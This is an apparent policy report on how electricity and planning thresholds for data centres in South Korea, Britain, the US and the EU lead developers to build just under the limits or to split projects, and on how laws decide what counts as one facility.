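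The business daily 머니투데이 later published results for August 2024 to March 2026. The table combines its article *'수도권 데이터센터' 몰리지만…전력망 '감당불가'→지방이 대안?* (2026) with its earlier *전력 있는 지방으로 분산?* (2026).

| | Capital region | Rest of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for the first technical review | 522 | 214 |
| KEPCO could not supply | 279 (53%) | 27 (13%) |
| Projects in the main review | 24 | 52 |
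| Projects that passed | 10 | 49 |

The two articles give slightly different figures for the last column. The later one gives a pass rate of 89.7% outside the capital region, while 49 out of 52 is 94%. The contrast with the capital region is large either way, and only one project in the city of Seoul passed.

The 1.9% success rate that Korean newspapers often quote for the capital region, which is 10 approvals out of 522 applications, exaggerates the odds against a serious project. KEPCO turned down 279 applications at the first stage, and only 24 of the remaining 243 had gone through the main review. The others may have been waiting or preparing their documents, or their developers may have given up. Developers in the region submitted hundreds of applications averaging 64 MW, although with a 1.9% chance of success, the formula above would make any plan below about 520 MW not worth submitting.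 In the main review, 10 of the 24 applications passed, which gives a better idea of the risk at that stage and implies that developers would shrink plans of up to 24 MW.

### The rise of the 9 MW data centre

In 2024 Korea's data-centre industry warned that the 10 MW threshold might increase demand for small sites near Seoul, according to Asia Business Daily's *If 100km Away from Capital Area, Circuit Fees Increase by 5 Billion*. The industry argued that this would waste energy because small sites lack economies of scale.

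Applications for small sites have since risen sharply. The best figures come from a KEPCO list of data-centre electricity applications, which the member of parliament Lee Yong-woo obtained. 세계일보's *내 집 옆 전자파 공포” vs “미니 DC, 지나친 우려* (2026) analysed the list by contracted power.

| Year of application | Under 10 MW | All sizes | Share under 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 0 | not reported | |
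| 2023 | 1 | not reported | |
| 2024 | 2 | not reported | |
| 2025 | 33 | 42 | 79% |
| January–August 2026 | 66 | 88 | 75% |

Of the 66 small applications in 2026, 63 were in the capital region and 51 in Seoul itself.

The list leaves out applications that KEPCO has already connected or that the applicants withdrew. A small data centre takes only about six months to build, so any small projects from 2023 and 2024 have had the most time to drop off the list. The real increase is therefore probably smaller than the recorded rise from 2 to 33. The share of small sites may also be too high, because projects of 10 MW or more can spend a long time in the assessment before they apply for electricity. Still, the change looks too large to result only from how the list is kept. In separate ministry data, the 47 data-centre applications in 2023 totalled 3,091 MW, an average of about 66 MW.

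A rise in the number of small data centres counts as bunching only if their sizes cluster just below the cut-off. There is some evidence of this, though it is weaker than the evidence for the rise itself. According to 전자신문's *대형 막히자 '9㎿'로 몰린다…수도권 '소형 AIDC' 급증* (2026), developers are pursuing more than 30 projects under 10 MW in the capital region, most of them around 9 MW. This is an industry estimate, with no published list of sizes. At least one small project, under construction in Seoul's Geumcheon district, is well below the cut-off at 4.98 MW.

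Small data centres are also attractive for other reasons. The vacancy rate in data centres near Seoul is below 3%, and monthly rent per kilowatt rose from about 140,000 won in 2019 to 250,000 won in 2025. A large site usually takes three years or more to build. The industry says the new sites are "edge" data centres, small facilities close to users for services that need a fast response, and that Seoul is the natural place for them.

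These explanations account for small sites in Seoul better than for 9 MW sites in particular, since a company serving nearby users might want 3 MW or 6 MW just as often. Developers also had a technical reason to stay below 10 MW long before the assessment existed. KEPCO normally supplies customers of up to 10 MW at 22.9 kilovolts and larger ones at 154 kilovolts, and a customer at the higher voltage needs its own substation. This voltage difference can't explain a jump that came in 2025, whereas the assessment, rising rents and the AI boom all fit the timing.

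Outside the capital region, small applications are rare. This could be because the assessment is easy to pass there, so developers have less reason to avoid it, but edge data centres would also be rare there because most of their customers live near Seoul. Most likely, the assessment caused a substantial part of the increase and strong demand made it profitable to respond by building small. The published counts are not enough to estimate what percentage is due to the assessment or to demand.

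The model also predicts a gap just above the threshold. The number of large applications in Korea's capital region rose from 210 in September 2025 to 522 in March 2026, but these figures cannot show whether there is a gap because the published totals put a 12 MW project and a 300 MW project in the same category.

Data centres below the cut-off avoid the grid assessment, and environmental groups told 세계일보 that small ones almost never need an environmental impact assessment either. Korean building law classes them as broadcasting and communications facilities, so a district can generally permit one without notifying the neighbours. Residents of Geumcheon have protested against several projects over fears of fire and electromagnetic radiation, and they accuse developers of splitting larger schemes into 9.9 MW projects. One developer replied that simulated radiation was below 1% of the legal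 limit.

Critics also expect many of these buildings to fail. The 전자신문 editorial *수도권 데이터센터 난개발은 막아야* (2026) argues that converted offices lack the ceiling height, floor strength and cooling for dense AI servers, and that a site held below 10 MW has no room to grow. It calls on the government to check the business case of projects under the threshold too. These failures are a prediction, and vacancies are currently so few that developers can find tenants for almost anything they build.

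### Large sites move away from Seoul

For large projects, the assessment seems to have shifted power demand away from the capital region, as the government wanted. 이 (2026) reported in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다* that by November 2026 the pilot had covered 28 data-centre cases in the capital region, totalling 1.9 gigawatts, and 64 elsewhere, totalling 7 gigawatts. So 79% of the capacity was outside the capital region, although 71% of first-stage applications up to March had been inside it.

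정 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 전력 대책⋯한·미·일의 차이*, pointed out that those gigawatts may not lead to investment or construction, especially if the regions can't supply the power in time. The 63 small applications near Seoul in 2026 also offset some of the shift. At just under 10 MW each, they would add up to at most about 630 MW, a third of the capacity that went through the pilot there. They cover eight months of applications, and developers may not build all of the projects.

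Moving a site has costs that the grid assessment doesn't change. The industry estimated that placing a 40 MW data centre about 100 km outside the capital region would add 5 billion won a year in communication line charges. That is roughly 4% of the 120 billion won a year that 40 MW of fully let space would bring in at 250,000 won per kilowatt a month. Finding tenants is a harder problem, because ordinary developers need a large tenant before banks will lend to them. 머니투데이 noted that two big projects outside the region, a 60 MW Samsung SDS site in Gumi and the national AI computing centre in Haenam, both had customers from the start.

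### The line moves in 2026

The government ran the assessment as a pilot for more than two years. It twice announced detailed rules but failed to adopt them, partly because of industry opposition, according to 머니투데이's *갈팡질팡 평가에 반쪽짜리 특별법…데이터센터 운명도 안갯속* (2026). It changed the pilot's procedures in November 2025, and permanent rules took effect on 16 November 2026.

The threshold is still 10 MW, but the duty above it is now harder to satisfy near Seoul. Data centres there need 75 points out of 100, while other industries, and data centres elsewhere, need 70. Technical criteria account for 55 points and other criteria for 45. A project can lose up to 15 points for its location and another 5 if the area already uses a lot of electricity for its size. A project that loses all 20 and earns none of the 10 points for local electricity self-sufficiency can score at most 70 before any bonus. That was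 enough to pass under the old mark, but the project would now need a bonus, which it could earn by, for example, offering land for a substation. Some grid overloads also mean automatic failure, whatever the score.

In the model, this lowers p and widens the range of plans that developers would shrink to under 10 MW. Developers also have to assess any expansion that takes a smaller user to 10 MW, so they can't avoid the assessment by building at 9 MW and expanding to 10 MW later.

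Outside the capital region, the government is moving the other way. Parliament passed a special act for AI data centres in May 2026, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027. *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026) reports that a draft decree published on 20 November would exempt AI data centres there from the assessment if their contracted capacity is 50 MW or less. The exemption covers new buildings, extensions and conversions. Developers would have to name a construction start date within a year of registering, to prevent them from holding exemptions for projects they don't intend to build. Comments are open until 30 December.

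If the decree passes, the cut-off will be 10 MW near Seoul and 50 MW for AI data centres elsewhere. The model predicts much less bunching just below the 50 MW cut-off. With a pass rate of 90 to 94%, the risk of refusal would lead developers to scale back only plans between 50 MW and about 53 to 56 MW. Delay and paperwork would widen that range somewhat. A cluster at 49 MW outside Seoul would therefore suggest that developers mind the time the assessment takes more than the chance of failing it.

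### British solar farms at 49.9 MW

Energy projects have faced size thresholds for longer than data centres have. In England, for example, a solar farm above 50 MW used to need national planning approval, while a smaller one needed only the local council's permission. The national route takes more preparation and costs more, so developers proposed many farms of 49.9 MW.

Solar farms are easy to size just below a cut-off because they consist of thousands of identical panels. There is no technical or commercial need for a capacity of exactly 49.9 MW. Capacity is officially measured by the output of the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current for the grid, so a farm can have considerably more than 49.9 MW of panels behind 49.9 MW of inverters. The extra panels raise output on dull days, but some of their power is wasted around noon in summer.

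In its 2024 consultation on planning reform, the government treated this clustering as a problem. It argued that the 50 MW threshold was distorting the market, because solar panels had improved so much since 2008 that a medium-sized farm could now exceed it. The threshold for solar and onshore wind rose to 100 MW on 31 December 2025, as the law firm TLT noted in its blog post *Data centres*.

The 49.9 MW farms are good evidence that developers choose sizes to stay below the threshold. They are weaker evidence of how much capacity the country lost as a result, since that requires estimating how large each farm would otherwise have been. Some would have been 49 MW anyway, and some would have been 80 MW. Other rules also shared the planning rule's threshold. Britain's standard exemption from needing an electricity generation licence stops at 50 MW for many power stations, and some grid requirements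 change there as well.

Raising the planning threshold while leaving the others in place helps show which rules caused applications to cluster at 49.9 MW. If the planning rule was the cause, new applications at that size should become rare, and some should appear just under 100 MW instead. If the cluster stays where it is, the licence and grid rules had more influence. Applications take years to prepare, so those from early 2026 mostly reflect decisions developers made under the old threshold.

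Data centres are likely to cluster less tightly just below a cut-off than solar farms do. A solar developer sells electricity, and each extra megawatt is worth about the same as the last. A data-centre developer often sells a whole building to one customer, who may care more about getting 60 MW than about avoiding an assessment.

### How little is measured for data centres

There is little measured evidence for data centres themselves. It comes mostly from the Korean counts, which run from 2020 to August 2026 but omit completed and withdrawn projects. The counts show that small applications rose after the assessment began. But they group all projects under 10 MW together, so they can't be used to compare the number at 9 to 10 MW with the number at 7 to 8 MW, as a bunching estimate requires. The newspaper reports of 9 MW projects rely on industry sources.

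Better measurement would need little new data. KEPCO knows the contracted capacity, date and location of every application, including those it has dropped from the list. A researcher could use these figures to compare the sizes developers requested before and after August 2024, separately for Seoul and the rest of the country.

Britain could track from the start whether developers size projects to stay below a cut-off. Ofgem has not yet introduced its proposed charge at 40 MW, so the current queue shows the sizes developers wanted before the charge existed, or at least before they knew how large it would be. But the published figures put all 47 projects between 10 and 50 MW in one band. Researchers would need the size of each project to tell, a few years from now, whether more developers were choosing sizes just below 40 MW.

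## What counts as one facility: splitting and phasing

The splitting alleged by Geumcheon's residents works only if South Korea's grid rules count each project separately. If the 10 MW threshold applies to each electricity contract, three neighbouring 9.9 MW contracts all stay below it. If it applies to everything a developer builds on the same block, the total is 29.7 MW and the developer must submit an assessment.

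### The unit behind the number

A building is the easiest unit to recognise, but a developer can put up several. A parcel is a plot with its own entry in the land register, and owners can divide or merge parcels with some paperwork. A grid connection is the point where a site takes its power, and large sites often have more than one so that a failed cable doesn't shut them down.

A campus is a group of buildings that work together. This is closest to what most people mean by a data centre, but someone has to decide which buildings belong to it. A permit covers whatever the applicant included in the application. Some rules use the owner as the unit to limit the combined capacity of its sites, wherever they are, but an owner or operator can set up subsidiaries.

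Most laws start from one of these units and add an aggregation rule, which determines when separate buildings, phases or sites count together. These rules usually depend on distance, ownership, function and time. Each criterion misses some cases. For example, a distance test misses two linked sites on opposite sides of a town, and an ownership test misses two companies that share a substation.

### Four ways to divide a development

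The simplest way to split a data centre is to put it in separate buildings. Developers also do this where no threshold applies, because a large customer often wants a building to itself and a fire in one building doesn't stop the others. Separate buildings look more like avoidance when each has its own substation even though a shared one would have been cheaper.

Developers commonly build data centres in phases, because they rarely have tenants for the whole site on the first day and the grid company may be able to supply only part of the power at first. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects phasing. According to its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), a large customer submits a plan listing the steps and dates by which it will reach its peak demand. Phasing becomes suspicious if a developer has already bought the land and reserved the power for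 a much larger project, but applies only for a small first phase and doesn't mention the rest.

A developer can also put each building into a separate legal entity. This is standard in property finance because it lets a lender take security over one building, or an investor buy it, without taking on the debts of the others. Applications from separate companies are therefore weak evidence that a developer is avoiding a threshold. The evidence is stronger if the companies have no lenders, customers or managers of their own.

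The fourth way is to get separate permits for the data centre and its power plant. Different authorities usually regulate buildings and air pollution, and a specialist energy company may own the plant. But if the plant has no other customer and the data centre's application describes the power supply as someone else's responsibility, the planning authority may approve the buildings without considering the engines beside them.

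### Telling a commercial split from avoidance

Florida made motive part of its rule for electricity customers of 50 MW or more. Florida Statutes' *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) prohibits a customer from separating the load at a single location into several smaller connections "to avoid being classified as a large load customer". Proving that motive would be difficult, because a customer can nearly always say it wanted the extra connections for reliability.

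The definition prevents much splitting without requiring proof of motive. It measures peak load at a single location, so adding connections there shouldn't change the total. It also counts everyone with a "colocation or similar agreement" at the location, so a landlord can't avoid the threshold by having each tenant contract for its own power. But it doesn't add up one owner's loads in different places, as the earlier example of two 45 MW sites showed.

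Courts and planning authorities often infer from the facts whether projects belong together. In *Wingfield v Canterbury City Council* (2019), an English planning case, the judge listed whether the projects had a common owner, whether the authority was deciding the applications at the same time, whether the projects depended on each other, and whether each could stand alone. New York's guidance on environmental reviews has a similar list, which also includes whether approving one phase commits the agency to approving the next.

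A regulator could also compare costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that splitting a 120 MW campus into three requires two more substations costing $16 million, but saves a $20 million duty by keeping each part under the threshold. The split makes financial sense only because of the duty. If the developer builds identical campuses with separate substations where there is no threshold, the design is probably its normal one. Neither comparison is conclusive, but both rely on documents the developer already has, such as board papers, land options and tenant brochures.

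A simpler option is to make applicants declare what they are building. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, point out that the state's environmental agency can require an applicant to state in writing whether its application relates to a data centre. This includes companies that apply only to run generators. The answer becomes part of the application, so a false one would be a breach, which is easier to punish than structuring a project to avoid a threshold.

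Lawmakers can also ignore motive and count parts as one facility whenever the parts meet a factual test. This is more predictable, but it will sometimes combine projects that are separate for ordinary reasons.

### European law on splitting projects

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive requires authorities to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them. Some types always need an assessment. For others, member states can set thresholds, examine projects case by case, or do both. The directive has no category for data centres, so authorities usually treat them as industrial estates or urban development, both in the second group. In Ireland, for example, an industrial estate development needs an assessment if it covers more than 15 hectares.

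The leading case on splitting is also Irish. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice examined area thresholds for planting forests, reclaiming land and extracting peat. Many small peat projects had together destroyed valuable bog, yet no peat project had undergone an assessment. The Court found that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds based only on size, without considering the sensitivity of the location or ensuring that developers couldn't defeat the directive by splitting projects. The Court didn't require evidence that any particular developer had split a project on purpose, only that the thresholds exempted projects that together were likely to do significant harm.

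Later judgments applied the principle to different kinds of division:

| Case | What was divided | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Commission v Spain* (2004) | A long-distance railway, into short sections | Spain should have assessed a 13 km section, because otherwise a state could exclude a whole line by approving it in pieces |
| *Ecologistas en Acción* (2008) | Works on Madrid's ring road, into separate projects | The national court had to check whether the works needed an assessment when taken together |
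| *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten* (2009) | A power line, by the border between Austria and Italy | Austria had to assess its part, although that part alone was shorter than the 15 km threshold |
| *Salzburger Flughafen* (2013) | An airport's expansion, over time | Authorities had to consider the new works together with a terminal that the airport had already added |

These cases establish two duties. If the parts are really one project, the authority adds up their sizes, compares the total with the threshold and assesses the whole. If they are separate projects with overlapping effects, each keeps its own permit and its own size, but the authority has to consider the others when deciding whether an assessment is needed. Three unrelated data centres that share an airshed and a river might be in the second situation. Their owners wouldn't become joint applicants, but a planning authority couldn't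 dismiss each one as too small to matter.

Apple's plan for a data centre near Athenry, in County Galway, tested whether planners must assess every phase of a project at the outset. In 2015 Apple applied to build one data hall, and its master plan showed that it might eventually build eight. Local objectors argued that the planning board should have assessed all eight. The High Court rejected their case in 2017, and Apple abandoned the project in May 2018, blaming delays in the approval process. In April 2019 the Supreme Court dismissed the objectors' appeal in *Fitzpatrick v An Bord Pleanála*. It held that the board had to assess the development Apple had applied for, and take the rest of the master plan into account as far as practically possible at that stage. Each later hall would need its own permission.

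The objectors therefore lost, although the later phases were relevant. The first hall had undergone an environmental assessment, so Apple hadn't used phasing to escape one, and the dispute was over how much the assessment had to cover. A developer whose first phase stayed below a threshold would be in a weaker position if a published master plan showed the seven later phases.

A data centre's power supply may be harder to separate from it than a later phase. In *Ó Grianna v An Bord Pleanála* (2014), the Irish High Court decided that a wind farm in County Cork and its grid connection were one project under the directive, although the developer had applied only for the turbines. Turbines are useless without a connection, and so is a data centre. The argument is at least as strong for a gas plant that exists only to run the data centre. Extending the decision to data centres is an inference,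 however, and it would be weaker for one that could run entirely from the grid and added a gas plant later to save money.

### When generators form one source under US law

The US Clean Air Act sets thresholds in tons of pollution instead of megawatts. In areas that meet national air standards, a new "major" source has to go through a demanding review, including an analysis of the best available pollution controls. The threshold is 250 tons a year of a pollutant for most sites and 100 tons for certain listed types, including some power stations. In areas that don't meet the standards, it can be as low as 10 tons.

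Data centres reach these figures through their backup generators. Take a 40 MW building with sixteen 3 MW diesel generators, two of them spares. Regulators normally assume that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year, even if it actually runs for 20. At 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, each generator could emit about 10 tons:

3,000 kW × 500 hours × 6 g = 9 tonnes, or 9.9 US tons.

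The building could emit about 160 tons, below the 250-ton threshold, but three such buildings could emit about 480 tons. The operator can often stay below the threshold without splitting the project by accepting a legal limit of 250 operating hours a year for each generator, which reduces the total for all three buildings to about 240 tons.

The three buildings count as one source only if they are on "contiguous or adjacent" properties, under "common control", and in the same "industrial grouping". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted this definition in 1980, after a federal court told it in *Alabama Power v. Costle* to stay close to the ordinary idea of a plant.

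Adjacency has caused the most litigation. The EPA once argued that sites some distance apart could be adjacent if they depended on each other. A federal appeals court rejected this in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a case about a gas-processing plant and its wells, spread over some 43 square miles. The court held that adjacency depends on physical distance, and the EPA adopted that reading for most industries in 2019. The EPA set no maximum distance. Plots on either side of a road can be adjacent, but a private cable between two distant plots doesn't make them adjacent.

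In a 2018 letter about a landfill and a neighbouring gas-processing company, the EPA defined common control as one company's power to dictate decisions that affect the other's air-pollution obligations. Neither a loose corporate tie nor buying all of a neighbour's output establishes control by itself. If a data-centre company bought power from an independent gas plant next door, and the contract left the plant's owner in charge of emissions, the two might therefore be separate sources.

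The industrial grouping comes from the first two digits of an old classification code. Data processing is in group 73 and electricity generation in group 49, which suggests that a data centre and its power plant are different sources. But the EPA puts a facility that mainly supports another in the same group as the one it supports. A plant that sends nearly all its power to the data centre would probably count as support, while one that sells mostly to the public grid would not.

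The wording also makes phasing possible. An existing site below the major-source threshold can expand without the full review unless the expansion would be a major source by itself. In principle, a site with potential emissions of 240 tons could add another 240 tons and go through the review only for later changes. Regulators can reject this if the two phases were one project from the start. At sites that are already major, an expansion adding 40 tons of nitrogen oxides can trigger a review, and the EPA combines changes that are "substantially related", technically or economically. Changes aren't combined just because they happen close together, and once the earlier one has operated for three years, regulators may presume that they are unrelated.

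Disputes over data centres have mostly concerned gas turbines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had applied for a permit for 15. The group alleged that together the turbines were a major source operating without a permit. Local officials said portable turbines didn't need one for their first 364 days. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The permit covered future operation and was not a finding that xAI had broken the law by running the others.

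Opponents of Project Jupiter, a large data-centre campus planned in southern New Mexico, made a more direct allegation of splitting in late 2025. The developer had applied separately for two gas-fired power plants, each with estimated emissions just under 250 tons a year of a key pollutant, and opponents said the two should count as one. The estimates alone don't prove splitting, because developers who accept a legal cap usually choose one just below the threshold, whether they have one plant or two. Stronger evidence would be that both plants serve the same campus, are close together and are controlled by the same company, since the legal test depends on those facts.

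### "Same site or contiguous sites" in New York

New York's July 2026 order, which paused some state permits for data centres of 50 MW or more, defines a data centre broadly, as "a facility or group of facilities located on the same site or contiguous sites" (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). The definition covers facilities that consume "or can consume" 50 MW, so a developer can't avoid the pause by promising to use only 45 MW of a site designed for 60 MW.

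Those words contain no ownership test. Under a literal reading, two 30 MW data centres with different owners on neighbouring plots form one 60 MW data centre. This prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting a project among subsidiaries, but it could also mean that a company with a small project needs to know what its neighbour is planning. "Group" may imply some connection beyond being next to each other, and the state's environmental agency would have to decide whether it does.

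"Contiguous" normally means touching, so a developer might avoid having two 45 MW buildings counted as one facility by leaving someone else's field between them. It is less clear whether a public road would have the same effect. A clause covering "adjacent" land, like the one in the Clean Air Act, would bring in buildings separated by smaller gaps.

The state legislature's bill, which both houses passed on 4 June 2026, instead covers a "combination of commonly owned or controlled facilities at the same site", according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). An earlier bill also captured facilities of affiliates under common control, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. Both bills would count the facilities of a developer's subsidiaries together, but not those of unrelated neighbours.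 But the version that passed doesn't mention contiguous sites, so a single owner of two adjoining plots could argue that they are two sites. The governor issued the order instead of acting on this bill, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The order's wording leaves less room for phasing because, as Kosek and Lee note, it covers expansion as well as construction. An operator could still build 45 MW during the pause. If it then applied to add 10 MW, the pause would apply to that second phase, because the data centre would be able to use 55 MW.

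### A "single site" in Texas

Texas applies special rules to electricity customers of 75 MW or more. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, defines a large load as "one or more facilities at a single site" with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW, "behind one or more common points of interconnection or service delivery points". A customer with three buildings on one site therefore can't get below the threshold by giving each building its own meter. The national grid-reliability body's definition, quoted in ps-wiki's *Large Load* (2025), has similar wording but depends on whether the load can endanger the grid, not on a fixed number of megawatts.

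ERCOT has closed one phasing gap. Its interim process, which began in 2022, covered a new site if its demand would reach 75 MW within two years. A developer planning 60 MW in the first year and another 60 MW in the third could therefore stay outside the process at first. New rules that took effect on 15 December 2025 removed the two-year limit. They also removed the lower 20 MW threshold for sites next to a power plant, so some of those smaller sites are now exempt.

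ERCOT applies its process to a new large load, and to a change that increases an existing facility's peak demand by 75 MW or more. A developer could build 70 MW and later add another 70 MW without either step reaching 75 MW, though the site would end up with 140 MW. One could argue that the site becomes a new large load when it passes 75 MW, but the expansion clause would then have little effect on sites that start small.

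The Texas law behind the newer standards is clearer on this. It applies them to new connections and expansions whenever "the total load at a single site" would exceed the threshold. The test is the total after the expansion, so the second 70 MW would bring the site within the standards. The law also covers a "successor in interest", meaning whoever takes over from the customer that made the request, so selling the project halfway through wouldn't restart the count.

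On 18 September 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a softer version of the standards it had proposed in March. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines for switching on their power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Lower costs above the threshold should make splitting less attractive, for the same reason that they reduce bunching.

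The commission has also had to decide whether to treat two loads alike in an emergency. The case concerned a second load beside a wind project, where the commission had already imposed a reliability condition. The commissioners rejected an argument that this condition made further cuts to the second load unnecessary. According to Utility Dive, they concluded that keeping the second load online while the first was cut off would undermine the aim of making generation available to the grid. The decision concerned how the loads should operate, not whether anyone had divided them to avoid a rule. It shows that regulators can treat two loads together for one purpose without deciding that they are a single facility for every purpose.

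Some Texas developers want the authorities to count related companies together. ERCOT is preparing Batch Zero, its first large group study of connection requests, and a project has to show that it is mature enough to enter. Developers asked whether a project company could rely on an affiliate's achievements. *Texas Approves Batch Zero Rules and Speed to Power Framework (PCLR)* (Sharma Frank, 2026) reports that ERCOT agreed in June 2026 and said it would use the definition of an affiliate in the state's utility rules. That definition generally starts at 5% of voting shares, a much looser link than the Clean Air Act's test, which is the power to dictate decisions.

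At the same meeting, a developer's lawyer complained that 250 MW of the company's load was eligible and 150 MW was not, although it was all one project. He wanted ERCOT to finish reviewing the remaining 150 MW before a July deadline. The commission approved the rules without granting his request. A developer that gains from being treated as several projects under one rule may want to be treated as a single project under another. That is harder when the regulator uses the same definition for both rules.

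### Three buildings of 40 MW

One developer could put three identical 40 MW buildings on adjoining plots or on plots a kilometre apart, or three unrelated companies could each build one on the adjoining plots. For each case, the table gives the capacity that each test would compare with its threshold. The Clean Air Act threshold is for pollution, so its row instead shows whose generators count together.

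| Test | Adjoining plots, one owner | A kilometre apart, one owner | Adjoining plots, three owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building or permit separately | 40 MW | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| New York order | 120 MW | 40 MW | 120 MW, read literally |
| New York legislature's bill | 120 MW if the plots are one site | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Texas large-load rules | 120 MW if the plots are one site | probably 40 MW | unclear |
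| Florida electricity law | 120 MW if the plots are one location | 40 MW | 40 MW, or 120 MW with a colocation agreement |
| Clean Air Act | generators for 120 MW | probably generators for 40 MW | generators for 40 MW |
| EU environmental assessment | 120 MW | 120 MW if it is one scheme | 40 MW, taking account of the neighbours' effects |

The differences matter because 40 MW is below the thresholds in the New York order (50 MW), Florida (50 MW) and Texas (75 MW), while 120 MW is above all three. They matter less under the New York bill, because its pause would start at 20 MW and cover each building even if the state counted them separately. If a threshold is low enough, splitting helps only developers willing to put up very small buildings.

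It is unclear whether data centres with three different owners would count as one facility in Texas, because ERCOT's definition refers to facilities at a site and not to who owns them, while the state law refers to customers. Three companies with separate contracts and substations would have a reasonable argument that they are three customers at three sites. The argument would be weaker if they shared a substation, and weaker still if one company had sold the other two their plots a month before applying.

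Moving the buildings a kilometre apart changes the result under every American rule in the table, but it may change little for the grid. If all three connect to the same substation, it still has to supply 120 MW. A kilometre makes a large difference to noise, so a noise rule may be quite reasonable in counting the buildings separately. Ownership affects neither the grid load nor the noise, but it matters if the rule requires a financial guarantee, because the regulator needs to know which company will pay. A rule about grid capacity could therefore add up the demand of every data centre connected to the same substation. It would then cover the developer that bought plots a kilometre apart, but whether it covered one company's project could also depend on which unrelated companies had connected there.

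## Exemptions by location, timing and purpose

A data centre whose combined buildings far exceed a threshold can still be exempt because of its location, as in the two areas where the Dutch ban allows hyperscale sites. It can also be exempt because of an early application, a favoured use or a private power plant. Most of these exemptions appear in New York, which has two versions of the same pause. One is an order already in force, and the other is a stricter bill that the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto.

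### Two pauses in New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to pause discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on a project's merits, for building or expanding data centres of 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide study of how data centres affect energy, water, air quality and noise. By May, nearly 12,000 MW of demand was waiting to connect to the state's grid, more than 8,000 MW of which had joined the queue in 2025.

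The order reversed Hochul's earlier position. In May, she had told reporters that she was not talking about a "flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The legislature then passed one on 4 June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers Send Hochul One-Year Ban on New Data Centers*.

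For a year, the bill would stop the environmental department from approving data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. According to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026), its permanent rules include separate electricity and water rates, developer-funded community programmes, and 90% renewable energy by 2040. Some of the labour and energy duties would start at 5 MW.

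The two pauses would also end differently. The bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026), sets a one-year pause but gives the state 18 months to finish an environmental report, so permits could resume six months before the report came out. Under the order, the length of the pause depends on how long the study takes. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline, although Hochul has described the study as taking about a year. The campaign group Climate Families NY accuses the governor of rushing a "shoddy" review that would end the pause too soon.

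### What each line catches

The projects that have made the news are all large. The biggest is a 500 MW data centre that Stream Data Centers plans at STAMP, an industrial park in Genesee County. The order would probably cover it, according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that the order put the developer TeraWulf's plans in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes, in question. Buffalo Toronto Public Media names a third project, on the site of a former coke plant in Tonawanda. The bill would also cover all of these by size, so they don't show what difference the lower threshold would make.

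The state totals suggest that a cut-off of 50 MW rather than 20 MW would exempt little of the power requested. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, counted 28 large data centres in the grid queue with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW (New York State Senate, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Even if five of them were between 20 and 50 MW, they would account for at most 250 MW, less than 3% of the total.

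However, lists like this one over-represent large projects. A 30 MW data centre may connect to a local utility's lower-voltage lines without entering the state grid operator's queue. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, takes its count of 25 planned sites from the market-data company Cleanview, which tracks only large hyperscale data centres whose power capacity it can identify. By contrast, the nine sites Cleanview lists as already running total 205 MW, or about 23 MW each. The 20 MW threshold would therefore mostly extend the moratorium to data centres of the size New York has now, while either threshold would stop the AI campuses developers want to build.

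### The arguments for 50 and for 20

The argument for a 50 MW threshold is that it halts the projects most likely to strain the grid while exempting regional data centres. A 50 MW site uses as much power as more than 45,000 homes, according to WXXI News. At that rate, a 20 MW site would use as much as about 18,000 homes. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order to the bill. Its president, Julie Samuels, called the governor's position "pretty moderate".

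It is hard to tell how much of this preference concerns the size threshold, because a company could dislike the wage and energy rules at any threshold. The Business Council of New York State attacked the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. In July, Samuels had also called the order's twelve months "far too long".

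The case for a 20 MW threshold is that noise, water use and generator fumes matter most to the people next door, and a 30 MW site beside houses may trouble them more than a 100 MW site in an industrial park. A lower threshold also makes it harder for developers to avoid the rules by building small. Gonzalez cites utility bills, water, pollution and the industry's lack of accountability in support of the bill, but gives no particular reason for choosing 20 MW.

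A short pause should cause little bunching just below a 20 MW or 50 MW threshold, because waiting costs developers much less than being refused. If a year's delay cost a tenth of a project's earnings, a 50 MW threshold would lead developers to shrink only projects planned at between 50 and about 56 MW (50 ÷ 0.9). For a 20 MW threshold, the range would be 20 to about 22 MW.

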